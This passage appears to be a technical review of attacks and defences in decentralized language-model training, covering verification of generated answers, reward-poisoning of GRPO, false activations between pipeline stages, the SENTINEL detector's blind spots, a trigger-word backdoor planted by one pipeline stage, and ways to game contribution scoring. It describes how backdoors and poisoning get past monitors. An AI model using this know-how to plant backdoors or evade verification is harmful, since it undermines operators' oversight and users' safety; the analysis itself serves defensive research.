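Ong and colleagues chose the largest values because rounding affects them least. Small values often result from subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which can leave mostly rounding error. In a test with 2,000 questions, almost all of the very large errors were in the smaller half of the values.

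Storing the position and size of each value would take six bytes. TOPLOC instead stores the coefficients of a polynomial, a formula whose curve passes through all 128 points, at two bytes per coefficient. For example, the points (1, 3) and (2, 5) lie on the line y = 2x + 1, so the coefficients 2 and 1 are enough to recover the value at either position. The verifier's own calculation gives the positions to look up. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space needed to store all the activations.

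TOPLOC still needs a tolerance. A computer stores a number as its leading digits and an exponent that gives its scale. The verifier accepts an answer if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the leading digits of the remaining numbers are close on average. The table shows how many exponents differed in Ong and colleagues' tests.

| Test | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model, different processors or software | at most 28 |
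| Same model, with an added instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| A different model | at least 125 |

TOPLOC made no mistakes in these tests. It also detected when the contributor had used two bytes per number instead of four, as long as the verifier used four. But Ong and colleagues chose the limit of 38 based on honest machines' errors in these same experiments, so the perfect score did not come from an independent test. They expect slight changes to the model or the instructions to be much harder to detect. They also warn that someone might look for questions that cause unusually large rounding errors, which could make honest contributors fail.

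Prime Intellect used TOPLOC to train a reasoning model with answers from contributors around the world. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports that verifiers can check answers up to 100 times as fast as contributors generate them. They can save more time by checking a random sample, with rewards for valid batches and penalties for invalid ones. Contributors who want the reward have a reason to be honest every time because they don't know which answers will be checked. The deposit calculation applies here too, but checking a 10% sample adds as little as 0.1% to the computation, so the operator can audit a much larger share of answers than of gradients.

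TOPLOC has an important gap. A contributor can write an answer with a small model and then run the large model over the finished text once, as the verifier does. The resulting record is valid because it shows only that the right model processed the text, not that that model wrote it. Ong and colleagues say that closing the gap requires a check on sampling, the process by which the model chooses each token. *INTELLECT-2* includes such a check and another on the data.

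### Correct answers with harmful content

The same gap lets a person insert text by hand. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2026) studies what malicious contributors can achieve with such insertions when participants share their answers and each train their own copy of the model.

They attacked Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method in which the model gives several answers to the same question. Each answer gets an advantage, which in the simplest version is its score minus the group's average. If two of four answers are right and score 1 while the other two score 0, the average is 0.5, so the right answers have an advantage of 0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. Training then makes every token in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely.

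An attacker can therefore submit an answer with a correct result and something harmful in the reasoning. The answer gets the full score, and training reinforces the harmful part along with the rest. In the experiments, the attackers inserted an irrelevant sentence, a false calculation or unwanted code. Robust averages don't help here because the participants exchange texts, which have no median.

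Blagoev and colleagues report that in as few as 50 rounds of training, up to 100% of the honest participants' answers contained the inserted material. In *Hail to the Thief*, a post about the research, Gensyn says that the irrelevant sentence spread almost completely within 20 rounds when a quarter of the participants were malicious. Keeping the correct results secret did not stop the attack. Attackers can instead have the model answer each question several times and use the most common result, according to the paper's earlier version, also titled *Hail to the Thief* (2025). The models in that version had about 1.5 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

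Blagoev and colleagues tried two defences. If all participants have the same model, each can calculate how likely that model would be to generate each token in an answer, and reject answers with tokens it would not have chosen. If their models differ, a separate language model can evaluate each answer and score any that contain errors or irrelevant material as zero.

In their summary, Blagoev and colleagues say that these defences stop every attack except one, in which the answers are correct but needlessly long. Such answers waste the other participants' time and teach their models to write needlessly long answers too. Gensyn's own figures, however, show that the probability check caught every answer with the irrelevant sentence but only about 20% of those with a false calculation, because language models assign fairly high probabilities to some wrong results. The judge blocked more than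 90% of the attacks on mathematical answers, but the researchers could not get it to work for code.

An answer can be harmful even if it is proven to come from the right model. Suppose the model uses a dangerous shortcut in one of every 50 correct answers. A contributor can generate several hundred answers and submit only those with the shortcut. The right model wrote them all, so they pass both TOPLOC and the probability check, but training on them makes the shortcut more common. An operator could prevent this selection by fixing the random numbers used to choose each token and making the arithmetic reproducible, so that each question has only one valid answer.

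This would not help once honest participants have learned the inserted sentence, because their models then assign it a high probability and it passes the probability check. The operator then needs a judge that examines the content of the answers and was not trained on the same data.

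## From 2023: corrupted signals between the stages of a pipeline

Workers in a pipeline send each other activations and activation gradients, which have no meaning outside the computation. Each worker holds only its own layers, so it cannot check whether the stage that sent these numbers computed them correctly. An answer produced for reinforcement learning is easier to check because it is a finished text, which any machine that has the model can verify.

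*Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) showed how much damage one dishonest stage can do and proposed a way to detect it. The method repeats every computation, and later work has looked for methods that need less computation.

### Why robust averages do not reach these signals

Robust averages suit parameter gradients because all the workers estimate the same quantity and training needs only the average. They don't suit activations, which are specific to particular texts. In the earlier example with six workers, A2 sends A3 the activations for four texts, and B2 sends B3 the activations for four others. A3 needs the activations for its own four texts, and a median of the two sets would not represent either group of texts.

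Lu and colleagues add that many runs have only one pipeline, so a worker has no counterpart at the same stage to be compared with. A robust rule would also have to run at every exchange between stages, rather than once per step as in data parallelism.

The workers can still use a robust rule to average each stage's parameter gradients across replicas, but one worker that sends false activations corrupts the gradients of its whole replica. Suppose a run has eight replicas of 16 stages, with one worker per stage, or 128 workers in total. Four faulty workers in four different replicas are only 3% of the total, but they corrupt half the gradients at every stage, so any rule that needs an honest majority fails. If each worker had a 5% chance of being faulty, about 56% of the replicas would contain at least one faulty worker.

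False activation gradients do less damage because they reach only the earlier stages.

This spreading also makes the attacker hard to find. When A2 sends false activations, A3's output is wrong too, although A3 is honest. Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that an error may be too small to notice at first and grow over several stages, so a check could miss the attacker and blame an honest worker further along.

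### Repeating the previous stage's work

Lu and colleagues tested two simple attacks, in which a middle stage either reversed the sign of every activation it sent or replaced the activation gradients with random noise. The first and last stages were always honest because they held the training texts and the correct answers.

The experimenters fine-tuned pretrained language models on new texts. The table shows the perplexity of the models after fine-tuning. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The percentages give the share of training steps in which the attack took place.

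| Model and texts | No attack | Reversed activations, 30% | Reversed activations, 70% | Random gradients, 30% | Random gradients, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, scientific abstracts | 22.6 | 20.9 | 1,383.8 | 56.1 | 1,384.2 |
| OPT-350M, web pages | 41.4 | 38.3 | 3,578.4 | 355.3 | 3,584.4 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, scientific abstracts | 35.3 | 28.9 | 843.4 | 23.4 | 275.4 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, web pages | 53.4 | 988.8 | 3,226.0 | 104.9 | 2,064.7 |

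Attacks in 70% of the steps ruined all four models. With attacks in 30% of the steps, some models did better than those trained without attacks. Lu and colleagues suspect that the models trained without attacks had memorized their training texts, because the experiments did not use dropout. This technique prevents memorization by randomly switching off parts of the network.

Their defence gives each stage a copy of the previous stage's layers. In a pipeline with stages 1, 2, 3 and so on, it works as follows:

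1. Stage 2 sends stage 3 its output, together with the input it used.
2. Stage 3 runs that input through its copy of stage 2's layers and compares the result with the output it received.
3. Stage 1 also sends its output directly to stage 3, so stage 2 can't lie about its input.
4. If anything doesn't match, stage 3 raises an alert.

The same checks run in the opposite direction for activation gradients. The experiments left out dropout because the two copies of each stage must stay identical.

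An alert does not show who is at fault. Stage 1 or stage 2 may have sent false numbers, or stage 3 may have raised a false alarm. The workers then send everything through a trusted central server, which narrows the suspects to two neighbouring stages. To avoid repeating the step, the server skips both stages and finishes the step with some layers missing.

When activations were reversed in half the steps, a Bloom model with seven billion parameters reached a perplexity of 818.4 on scientific abstracts without the defence and 27.9 with it, compared with 59.1 when there was no attack. In all eight combinations of model and texts, the defended model did better than the unattacked one. Lu and colleagues suggest that skipping layers had the same effect as dropout. The defence clearly stopped the damage, but these results can't show whether it would lower the quality of a properly trained model.

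*Position* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2024), the version presented at a conference a year later, describes this as a "100% detection strategy". However, two neighbouring stages can evade detection if they collude. Stage 2 can send false activations, and stage 3 can compute correctly from them without raising an alert. Stage 4 then checks stage 3's work against stage 2's false output and finds a match. The check would also need a tolerance for processors that round differently, and small changes within that tolerance could go undetected.

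The defence requires much more computation because every stage does its own work and repeats its predecessor's. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that this halves throughput, from 12,966 tokens per second to 6,483, because 160 of the 320 workers repeat the work of the other 160. They call the comparison conceptual, so the figures are not measurements of the system that Lu and colleagues built. Each worker also needs memory for two stages, which is a problem for volunteers whose graphics cards have room for only one.

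### How SENTINEL detects unusual signals

Dolatabadi and colleagues at Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralized training, designed SENTINEL to avoid repeating any work. It checks for signals that are statistically unusual for their stage.

All signals between stages pass through verifiers that the operator controls. The verifiers only compare numbers, so they don't need graphics processors. SWARM's trainers already relay these signals and could also check them. For a model with four billion parameters, Dolatabadi and colleagues put the rental cost at about $0.15 an hour for a verifier and $1.21 for a worker.

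For each stage, a verifier keeps separate running averages of the activations and activation gradients. The formula is the same as for worker momentum, except that it uses the average over all the stage's workers instead of one worker's gradient. In the main tests, β was 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for activation gradients. Only honest workers take part at first, so that the averages start from correct values.

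The verifier then measures how far each worker's signal lies from the running average. Even an honest signal differs from it, because it comes from particular texts, but the differences are usually of similar size for all honest workers. SENTINEL measures them in four ways:

- the average absolute difference between the entries
- the average squared difference after rescaling both sets of numbers to the same mean and spread, which compares their patterns
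- the share of entries with opposite signs
- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both sets onto random directions and compares how the resulting values are distributed

Suppose the running average is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, −0.4) and an honest worker sends (0.6, −0.1, 0.2, −0.5). The average absolute difference is 0.1, and all the signs agree. If an attacker flips the signs of the honest signal and sends (−0.6, 0.1, −0.2, 0.5), the average difference is 0.65 and none of the signs agree.

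To decide which differences are too large, the verifier looks at those it accepted over the past 100 steps. It sorts them and finds the quartiles q₁, q₂ and q₃, which divide them into four equal groups. It flags a new difference Γ if

|Γ − q₂| ≥ k(q₃ − q₁)

The factor k usually starts at 1.5 or 3, and the software adjusts it to keep the expected rate of false alarms low. If the quartiles are 0.09, 0.10 and 0.12 and k is 1.5, the verifier accepts differences between 0.055 and 0.145. It flags the reversed signal. It also flags a worker that does no work and sends back the running average, because a difference of zero is below this range. The verifier raises a flag if any one of the four measures gives an unusual result.

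A flagged signal still travels on to the next stage, so the attacker doesn't notice the detection. The verifier marks that part of the batch as tainted and notifies the verifiers at later stages, so they don't flag honest workers whose outputs it affects. During the backward pass, the verifiers replace the affected activation gradients with the running average so training can continue.

SENTINEL bans a worker after five violations, or immediately if a difference is more than about 100 times the limit. After 100 steps in a row without a violation, it subtracts one from the worker's count. This protects honest workers that occasionally produce unusual signals, but an attacker that misbehaves once every 101 steps never reaches five violations.

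If a verifier flags more than half of a stage's workers at once, it clears them all, on the assumption that the training data have changed. This rule makes sense if most workers are honest, but otherwise it clears the attackers.

### Tests with 128 workers

In the main experiments, Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters from scratch. The pipeline had 16 stages with eight workers each. Two workers in each stage were malicious, except in the first stage and the last two, where all were honest. The run lasted 5,000 steps, starting with the 1,000-step honest warm-up. About a quarter of the attackers became active at a time.

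The table gives the validation loss, the model's error on texts it did not train on. This loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity. Without an attack it was 3.82, a perplexity of about 46. "Old" signals came from 100 steps earlier, and "hidden noise" adapts the small shifts that Baruch and colleagues introduced in 2019.

| False signal | Attackers banned | Loss without SENTINEL | Loss with SENTINEL |
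|---|---|---|---|
| Activations: all zeros | 100% | 11.76 | 3.81 |
| Activations: old | 100% | 7.68 | 3.84 |
| Activations: hidden noise | 100% | 7.68 | 3.83 |
| Activations: all signs reversed | 100% | 4.11 | 3.82 |
| Activation gradients: all zeros | 100% | 3.94 | 3.83 |
| Activation gradients: old | 100% | 10.16 | 3.83 |
| Activation gradients: hidden noise | 79% | 4.18 | 3.94 |
| Activation gradients: all signs reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
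| Activation gradients: 1% of signs reversed | 0% | 3.98 | 3.99 |

A model that assigns equal probability to each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary has a loss of 11.76. The zeroed activations therefore left the model no better at predicting text than uniform guessing, while SENTINEL banned the attackers within about seven steps on average and prevented any lasting damage.

SENTINEL caught none of the attackers that reversed the signs of activation gradients, probably because these gradients vary so much from text to text that their running average is close to zero. Suppose the average for some entry is 0.01 and the correct value is 0.50. The correct value differs from the average by 0.49, and the reversed value, −0.50, differs from it by 0.51. The other three measures have the same weakness, since a signal that barely resembles the average looks just as unrelated to it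 when reversed.

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that the attacks SENTINEL misses have little effect on training. These attacks raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.17, which is small compared with the damage from zeroed activations. But a model with twice as many parameters, trained for the same number of steps, reached a loss of about 3.72 under attacks that SENTINEL detected. Doubling the model's size therefore lowered the loss by less than the worst of the missed attacks raised it. Strangely, reversing 1% of the signs did more harm than reversing all of them, and the same happened on two other training datasets.

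Other tests show which parts of the method matter. One version had no memory and compared each signal only with the current average. When attackers sent old activations, honest workers made up 77% of this version's bans, and the loss rose to 6.25. Against a mixture of attacks, using only the average absolute difference kept the loss at 3.88, while using any one of the other three measures alone let it rise above 6.

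### Mixed attacks, collusion and larger models

In the mixed test, three of every eight workers at the open stages were malicious, each using a randomly chosen attack. SENTINEL banned 92% of them, after 78 steps on average, and the loss was 3.83. About one in six of the workers it banned was honest. The run could do without them, but a volunteer who loses a deposit or payment because of a false alarm would have good reason to leave.

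Collusion makes detection harder because the attackers' signals also enter the running average. Dolatabadi and colleagues measured collusion as the share of attackers active at the same time. SENTINEL remained effective up to about 60%, but above that it flagged many more honest workers. One party with many identities could easily make all of them act at once. In the mixed test, all the attackers started at the same time, but each used a randomly chosen attack, so their false signals were less likely to pull the running average in the same direction.

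Another test used an attacker that knows how SENTINEL works. It keeps its own running average and sends signals based on an old version of that average, gradually pushed in a chosen direction. SENTINEL banned every such attacker. However, the attack was not subtle, since it raised the loss to 7.78 when there was no defence. An attacker that adjusted its signals to stay just inside the accepted range would be a harder test.

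Results on larger models were less consistent. On a model with 1.2 billion parameters, SENTINEL missed every worker that added noise to its activations, although the loss stayed at 3.74. When attackers sent old activations instead, it banned all of them, but only 37.5% of the workers it banned were malicious. Attackers made up the same share of all workers at the open stages, so banning everyone there would have been equally accurate.

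The largest model had four billion parameters and was trained on 176 workers. When attackers used a mixture of activation attacks, SENTINEL banned 69% of them, and the loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. Each of the 5,000 steps used 96 texts of 1,024 tokens, so the run processed about half a billion tokens. A full training run for a model of this size would use far more, so an attacker that escaped detection would have much longer to do damage.

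Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested SENTINEL in SWARM, where the route through the stages changes from batch to batch. They rented 128 machines that the provider could reclaim at any time and used 32 trainers as verifiers. SENTINEL kept training running normally under attacks that otherwise disrupted it, although only 15% of the attackers were active at once.

### What the proofs guarantee

Dolatabadi and colleagues support their claim about missed attacks with a theorem. Let τ be the detection limit, γ the share of attackers at a stage, and L a number that limits how quickly the distance measure can change. The theorem assumes that an attacker who escapes detection can have changed its signal by at most

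τ / (L(1 + γ))

It uses this limit to bound the error in the parameter gradients, then uses that bound to limit how far training ends from a point where the true gradient is zero.

The proof of the first step is flawed because it shows only that changes below this size escape detection. The theorem requires the converse, that every undetected change is below this size. The reversed activation gradients are a counterexample in practice, because SENTINEL did not detect them even though they differ from the correct signal by twice its length.

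Even with that step repaired, the guarantee could be weak for deep pipelines, because the theorem's error bound grows at each later stage by the most that stage could amplify the error. If that factor is 1.5 per stage, an error at the second of 16 stages could grow to about 290 times its original size.

SENTINEL also needs most workers at every stage to be honest. A majority in the whole run does not ensure this, since the attackers may happen to end up at the same stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues therefore calculated how many attackers the run can tolerate if it assigns workers to stages at random. With p stages of d workers each, every stage has fewer than d/2 attackers with probability at least 1 − ε if the total number of attackers b satisfies

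b ≤ dp/2 − p √( (d/2) × ln(p/ε) )

For the main experiments, p is 16 and d is 8. If the run accepts a 5% chance of failure, ln(16/0.05) is about 5.77, and the limit is

64 − 16 × √(4 × 5.77) ≈ 64 − 76.9 = −12.9

A negative limit means that the formula promises nothing, even for a single attacker. With 100 workers per stage, it gives

800 − 16 × √(50 × 5.77) ≈ 800 − 271.7 = 528.3

so the run can tolerate 528 attackers among 1,600 workers, or 33%. The formula first allows an attacker when each stage has 12 workers.

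The formula is cautious, and a direct calculation gives a better result for small runs. If 12 attackers are spread randomly over the 128 places in the main experiments, there is only about a 4% chance that any stage gets four or more. But the experiments had far more than 12 attackers, and the experimenters placed exactly two or three at each open stage. If each worker instead had an independent one-in-four chance of being malicious, at least one of the 16 stages would have four or more attackers about 86% of the time.

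Random assignment of workers to stages is also an assumption, and it may not hold in SWARM, where workers can move to a stage that is short of capacity. If four of the eight workers in a stage are attackers, that stage no longer has an honest majority. An attacker with many identities would need to get only a few of them into the same stage.

### What SENTINEL has to trust

The verifiers must be honest, since they see every signal and decide whom to ban. A dishonest verifier could replace correct signals or ban honest workers. Dolatabadi and colleagues expect the operator to run the verifiers, and leave open how volunteers could do so safely.

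The operator also needs honest workers at the first stage and the last two. A dishonest first stage could change the training texts, and a dishonest last stage could change the answers the model learns from, without either sending a statistically unusual signal.

During the warm-up, every worker must be honest. In an example from the paper, the operator starts with 40 of its own machines, one for each stage, and later adds 280 public ones. The operator's machines, 12.5% of the total, stay in the run in case volunteers leave. This arrangement is practical for a company, but a group of volunteers without a trusted operator couldn't use it.

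SENTINEL does not check the all-reduce within each stage, and Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest adding a robust rule there. In the mixed test, the loss rose only from 3.83 to 3.87 with Krum and 3.88 with Bulyan, so either rule can work with SENTINEL. But the attackers in that test falsified only the signals between stages. The test therefore did not show how well the rules handle false gradients. With eight workers per stage, Krum's guarantee covers two false gradients and Bulyan's covers one, fewer than the three attackers at each open stage.

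### A backdoor in one stage

All the attacks described so far try to ruin the model or slow its training. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev et al., 2026) showed that a worker holding a single middle stage can instead plant a backdoor. Unlike the attackers in earlier backdoor experiments with data parallelism, this worker has neither the whole model nor the training data.

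The experimenters took a Llama 3.2 model with about one billion parameters, which had already learned to refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. They split the model into four stages, and the attacker controlled the second. The attacker had prepared an altered version of its layers and gradually moved its parameters toward that version during training. The attacker wanted the finished model to answer dangerous requests only if the prompt contained a trigger word.

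A separate model judged whether the answers to dangerous requests were safe. It rated 80% of them safe after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 6% after the attack when the prompt contained the trigger. The validation loss on the financial conversations hardly changed, so an operator monitoring it would have seen a normal training run.

Ersoy and colleagues then trained the finished model again to refuse dangerous requests, but the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of them. The same training removed the backdoor when the attacker had inserted the whole alteration at the start instead of gradually. This extra training used a learning rate one tenth of that used in fine-tuning. Stronger training might also have removed the gradual backdoor, though perhaps the model would have lost some of what it had learned about finance.

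The attacker has to know the original model and which layers it will receive. These requirements are not much of an obstacle in an open run, because participants need the model and an attacker can prepare an alteration for each possible stage. A more important limitation is that the attacker held the only copy of its stage. In a run with several replicas, the attacker would have to spread the alteration to the other replicas through the all-reduce. A plain average would allow this, but a robust aggregation rule might limit it.

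SENTINEL could miss such a backdoor for several reasons. The training texts don't contain the trigger, so the verifiers never receive the signals it produces. The altered stage still performs well on ordinary texts, and if its activations change slowly enough, the running average shifts with them. If the attacker is the only worker at its stage, that average is computed entirely from the attacker's signals.

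The argument that missed attacks do little harm doesn't help here either, because it rests on training loss as the measure of harm. An attack that adds 0.01 to the loss would count as harmless even if it makes the model give instructions for making malware whenever someone types a certain word.

Neither group tested SENTINEL against this backdoor. Ersoy and colleagues leave defences to future work, and Dolatabadi and colleagues say their method does not address backdoors. The duplicated layers proposed by Lu and colleagues would probably have a better chance of detecting it. The copy at the next stage changes only through training, so its activations would differ from the attacker's once the alteration exceeded the rounding tolerance.

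## 2025 and 2026: what open training runs rely on

By 2025, the organizers of an open training run could choose among robust averages, random audits and recomputation checks, and SENTINEL followed a year later. The large pretraining runs of 2025 and 2026 made little use of these methods. Their operators either kept the most sensitive jobs for their own machines or paid contributors according to how much their updates improved the model. (INTELLECT-2 did check its contributors' work with TOPLOC, but they generated answers for reinforcement learning, not gradients.)

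Most of these runs had no reported attacks, so a good final model shows that the system handled machines that were slow or dropped out, but not that it would have stopped a saboteur.

### Payment for improving the model

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays people in digital tokens for useful computing. In 2025, the Templar project, which anyone could join without approval, used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 exchanges. Templar's developers wanted contributors to compete by using more data or better settings. A recomputation check would prevent this, because it accepts only the prescribed calculation. Their scoring system, Gauntlet, instead measures how much each update improves the model.

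According to *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, a validator (here, a machine that scores contributors) applies a scaled-down version of a contributor's update Δ to the current parameters θ. It compares the model's error L on a random sample D of the training texts before and after:

score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

The formula subtracts Δ because Δ, like a gradient, points toward higher error. The factor β is smaller than the learning rate because one contributor's update is noisier than the average of many. If the error falls from 3.000 to 2.996, the score is 0.004. An update that raises the error gets a negative score. The validator only has to run a few texts through the model, which takes far less work than producing the update.

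The validator could test only five contributors per round, and scores from different rounds were not comparable. So it ranked the five in each round and used the ranking to update their long-term ratings with OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games.

All contributors can read one another's updates, so someone could earn a good rating by copying. To discourage this, Gauntlet assigns each contributor its own sample of texts in every round. The validator calculates one score on the assigned texts and another on random texts, and keeps a running average μ of the sign of the difference:

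new μ = γμ + (1 − γ) × sign(score on assigned texts − score on random texts)

γ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how slowly μ changes. The sign is +1 if the update helped more with the assigned texts and −1 if it helped less. Training on a text usually improves predictions of that text most, so an honest contributor's μ rises above zero, while a copier's stays near zero. Gauntlet also multiplies μ by 0.75 whenever a contributor fails a basic check, for example by sending an update late or falling more than three steps behind the current model.

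The final score is μ times the rating. Each contributor's payment is proportional to the square of their lead over the lowest final score, so leads of 1, 2 and 3 points earn payments in the ratio 1:4:9. The average includes only the 15 contributors with the highest scores, weighted equally.

### How a contributor could game the score

Templar's developers square the scores to discourage people from splitting their hardware among many identities. An owner of ten processors earns more by running them all under one identity only if that identity's lead over the lowest score is more than √10 (about 3.2) times the lead a single processor would have. The combined lead may not always be that large, because ratings depend on rank rather than on the size of the improvement.

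A dishonest owner might not need to divide the hardware. Suppose the owner registers ten identities, trains one update on all ten assigned samples and submits it ten times with trivial changes. The update improves the model more on each identity's assigned sample than on random samples, so all ten identities get a positive μ. Each identity's rating also reflects all the owner's hardware. The owner then collects ten payments for one update and could fill ten of the 15 places in the average. This attack is an inference from the published rules, which include no separate test for near-identical updates.

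The score also offers little protection against backdoors. For a small β, it is approximately β⟨g, Δ⟩, where g is the true gradient on the sampled texts. A backdoor built from changes perpendicular to g therefore hardly affects it. (Templar keeps only the signs of the values, so the effect there is harder to predict.)

The validator also tests at most five of the 15 updates in each average. A contributor with a good rating who sends one harmful update therefore has at least a two-thirds chance that nobody scores it in that round. The developers acknowledge that Gauntlet may miss some malicious behaviour and that a bad update can get through before the sender's rating falls. They limit the damage by scaling every update to the same length. They say that this "significantly reduced the impact of byzantine peers", but do not report how many such contributors there were or what they did.

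Contributors also have to trust the validators. Several validators put up tokens as a deposit and jointly set the payments. But the one with the largest deposit alone decides whose updates enter the average, and it supplies the checkpoints that newcomers download. If it were dishonest, it could exclude honest contributors or give newcomers altered parameters.

### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run that used Gauntlet to train a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each contributor took 30 local steps per round and then sent 64 of every 4,096 values in its pseudo-gradient. With two bits for each value and 12 for its position, this is less than 1% of the full size. The run scaled the updates by their median length, so that a very long one could not dominate, and then applied their average rather than just the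 signs of the average.

In each round, a mean of 24.4 contributors sent updates, and 16.9 of these updates were included in the average, which was limited to 20. Lidin and colleagues say Gauntlet filtered out updates that seemed poor or copied. They do not say how many of these came from dishonest contributors, so the figures don't show whether Gauntlet stopped any sabotage.

They also count at least 70 different participants and call this a lower bound, because an identity on Bittensor can change owners. But one owner can also hold several identities, which is one of the abuses Gauntlet is meant to prevent, so the true number of people could be lower than 70.

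Each contributor needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which made false identities expensive. Cruz, whose company Macrocosmos develops a competing system, estimates in *Orion-100B* that such a machine rents for about $50 an hour and argues that almost nobody could join on those terms. At that price, an attacker would pay about $450 an hour to run nine of 17 contributing machines, though they would earn some of this back in tokens. Submitting one update under nine identities would cost less.

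The finished model answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 65.6% for Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B. This shows that the run worked despite its changing membership, but it is not evidence against a backdoor.

The developers kept control of the training recipe and changed the learning rates during the run. They also relied on Cloudflare, whose servers stored all the updates. Contributors needed no individual approval, but they still had to trust the developers' recipe, the validator's choices and Cloudflare's storage.

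### Which jobs Pluralis kept

Pluralis Research gave outsiders narrower jobs in its Pluralis-8B run, which used 330 contributed machines. Avraham and colleagues trained the model on 500 billion tokens between 14 May and 23 June 2026, using their system Agora. Only Pluralis's machines took part in the first 5,000 of 60,000 steps.

The pipeline had seven stages, and contributors could join only the middle five. Pluralis ran the first stage on eight machines and the last on 16, and kept four machines in each middle stage alongside up to 12 contributors. Pluralis evidently also ran the trainers, the programs that supply the texts and relay signals between stages. Contributors therefore could not falsify the training texts or the correct answers at the end of the pipeline.

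Only Pluralis's machines averaged the parameters. Avraham and colleagues chose this because a home machine might disconnect halfway through the averaging. Newcomers downloaded their parameters from checkpoints that Pluralis had saved, so a dishonest contributor couldn't send them an altered copy directly.

No contributor ever held the full model, but Pluralis had machines in every stage and could have put the parts together. Avraham and colleagues say that no single party ever holds the full model, though they acknowledge elsewhere that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

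Anyone could ask to join, but a service called the Authorizer decided who got in. It required at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a 200-megabit connection. With one exception, it accepted only consumer and workstation graphics cards. It admitted about 60 contributors at a time. Over the whole run, it received requests from 612 internet addresses and admitted 208 of them at least once, often after hours of waiting. Pluralis counted 176 different people or organizations behind the 330 machines.

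### What the Authorizer could check

The Authorizer also verified that each new machine ran an unmodified copy of the software. It then issued a signed credential that let other machines recognize the new one, and assigned the new machine to a stage that needed more machines. Credentials expired quickly, so Pluralis could remove a machine by refusing to renew its credential.

Verifying the software does not prove that a machine's owner returns honest results. Without trusted hardware, the owner can show the Authorizer the correct files and run something else, or run the correct program and alter its output. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin called the same kind of check in an earlier run, Node-0, "a weak form of verification". He wrote that Pluralis should eventually add robust optimization and checks at each stage, or something similar.

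In their account of Pluralis-8B, Avraham and colleagues mention no recomputation checks or robust averages. They also don't describe using SENTINEL, which Pluralis had developed and which could have run on the trainers. A separate monitor compared the machines in the run with the admission records and checked who had signed each progress report, but it did not check whether a worker's results were correct.

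Under 0.5% of the 3.33 million rejected requests failed for reasons such as an outdated or modified program, a blocked connection or an invalid access token. Avraham and colleagues don't say how many involved a modified program, or whether anyone had modified one to do harm.

### False sample counts

Each worker in Pluralis-8B reported its own count of the text samples it had processed. The published design uses these counts in two calculations, and a dishonest worker could exploit both. The attacks below are inferences from that design, so they may overlook limits that exist in the software but not in the published description.

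One calculation is the average of the workers' parameters. Every 20 steps, the workers in a stage send a twentieth of their parameters to Pluralis's machines, which compute

average = (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Here xᵢ is worker i's value for a parameter and wᵢ is the number of samples it says it has processed since the last exchange. With 16 workers and 2,048 samples per step, an honest worker processes about 2,560 samples in 20 steps. If one worker claims a million, its share of the total weight is

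1,000,000 / (1,000,000 + 15 × 2,560) ≈ 96%

After 20 exchanges, every parameter in the stage has gone through this average once. At about 50 seconds per step, that takes five and a half hours. By then, every worker that receives the averages has nearly the same parameters as the dishonest one.

A worker could control any weighted average by sending extreme parameters, even with an honest count, but a false count lets it do so with parameters that look ordinary. In Ersoy and colleagues' backdoor experiment, the attacker held the only copy of its stage, and a false count would give one worker among 16 almost the same control. However, that attacker started from a complete model and prepared the alteration in advance. This would be harder in a run that trains from scratch and keeps the first and last stages private.

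The workers in a stage also add up their published counts to decide when to update its parameters, and they take a step when the total reaches 2,048. If a dishonest worker claims 2,000 samples at the start of every step, the other 15 update after only 48 real samples, or about three each instead of the usual 128. Their gradients are then about six times as noisy.

Workers also publish their current step number, and every worker in a stage adopts the highest number published there. This resembles the weakness in Raft, where a faulty follower can unseat leaders by sending high numbers. The learning rate in Pluralis-8B was due to fall to 1% of its peak by step 154,900. A worker that published that step number too early could make the honest workers in its stage almost stop learning.

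The trainers know how many samples they have sent to each worker, so Pluralis could detect large overstatements by comparing that number with the one the worker reports. Avraham and colleagues do not describe such a comparison.

### Shutdown rules that the owner can remove

Each worker in Pluralis-8B also ran a program that shut it down in response to processor failures, invalid numbers in the gradients or lost connections. The program also stopped a worker that had failed in two of its last three attempts to average parameters. These rules remove honest volunteers' defective machines without any action from the operator, but a dishonest volunteer can delete the rules and stay in the run.

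In their experiments, Avraham and colleagues trained a model with about one billion parameters and made some workers time out in every averaging round without shutting down. Training slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the expected workers completed the rounds, and recovered after the faulty workers had left. In a Pluralis-8B stage with 16 workers, three faulty workers of this kind would lower participation to 81%. Pluralis could stop renewing those workers' credentials, but only after someone noticed the problem.

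The waiting period for newcomers had the same weakness. A newcomer's software absorbed the other participants' parameters for 400 steps, then processed texts for another 100. Throughout, it reported a weight of zero in the average to protect the model from outdated parameters. A dishonest newcomer could change the software to report a positive weight immediately.

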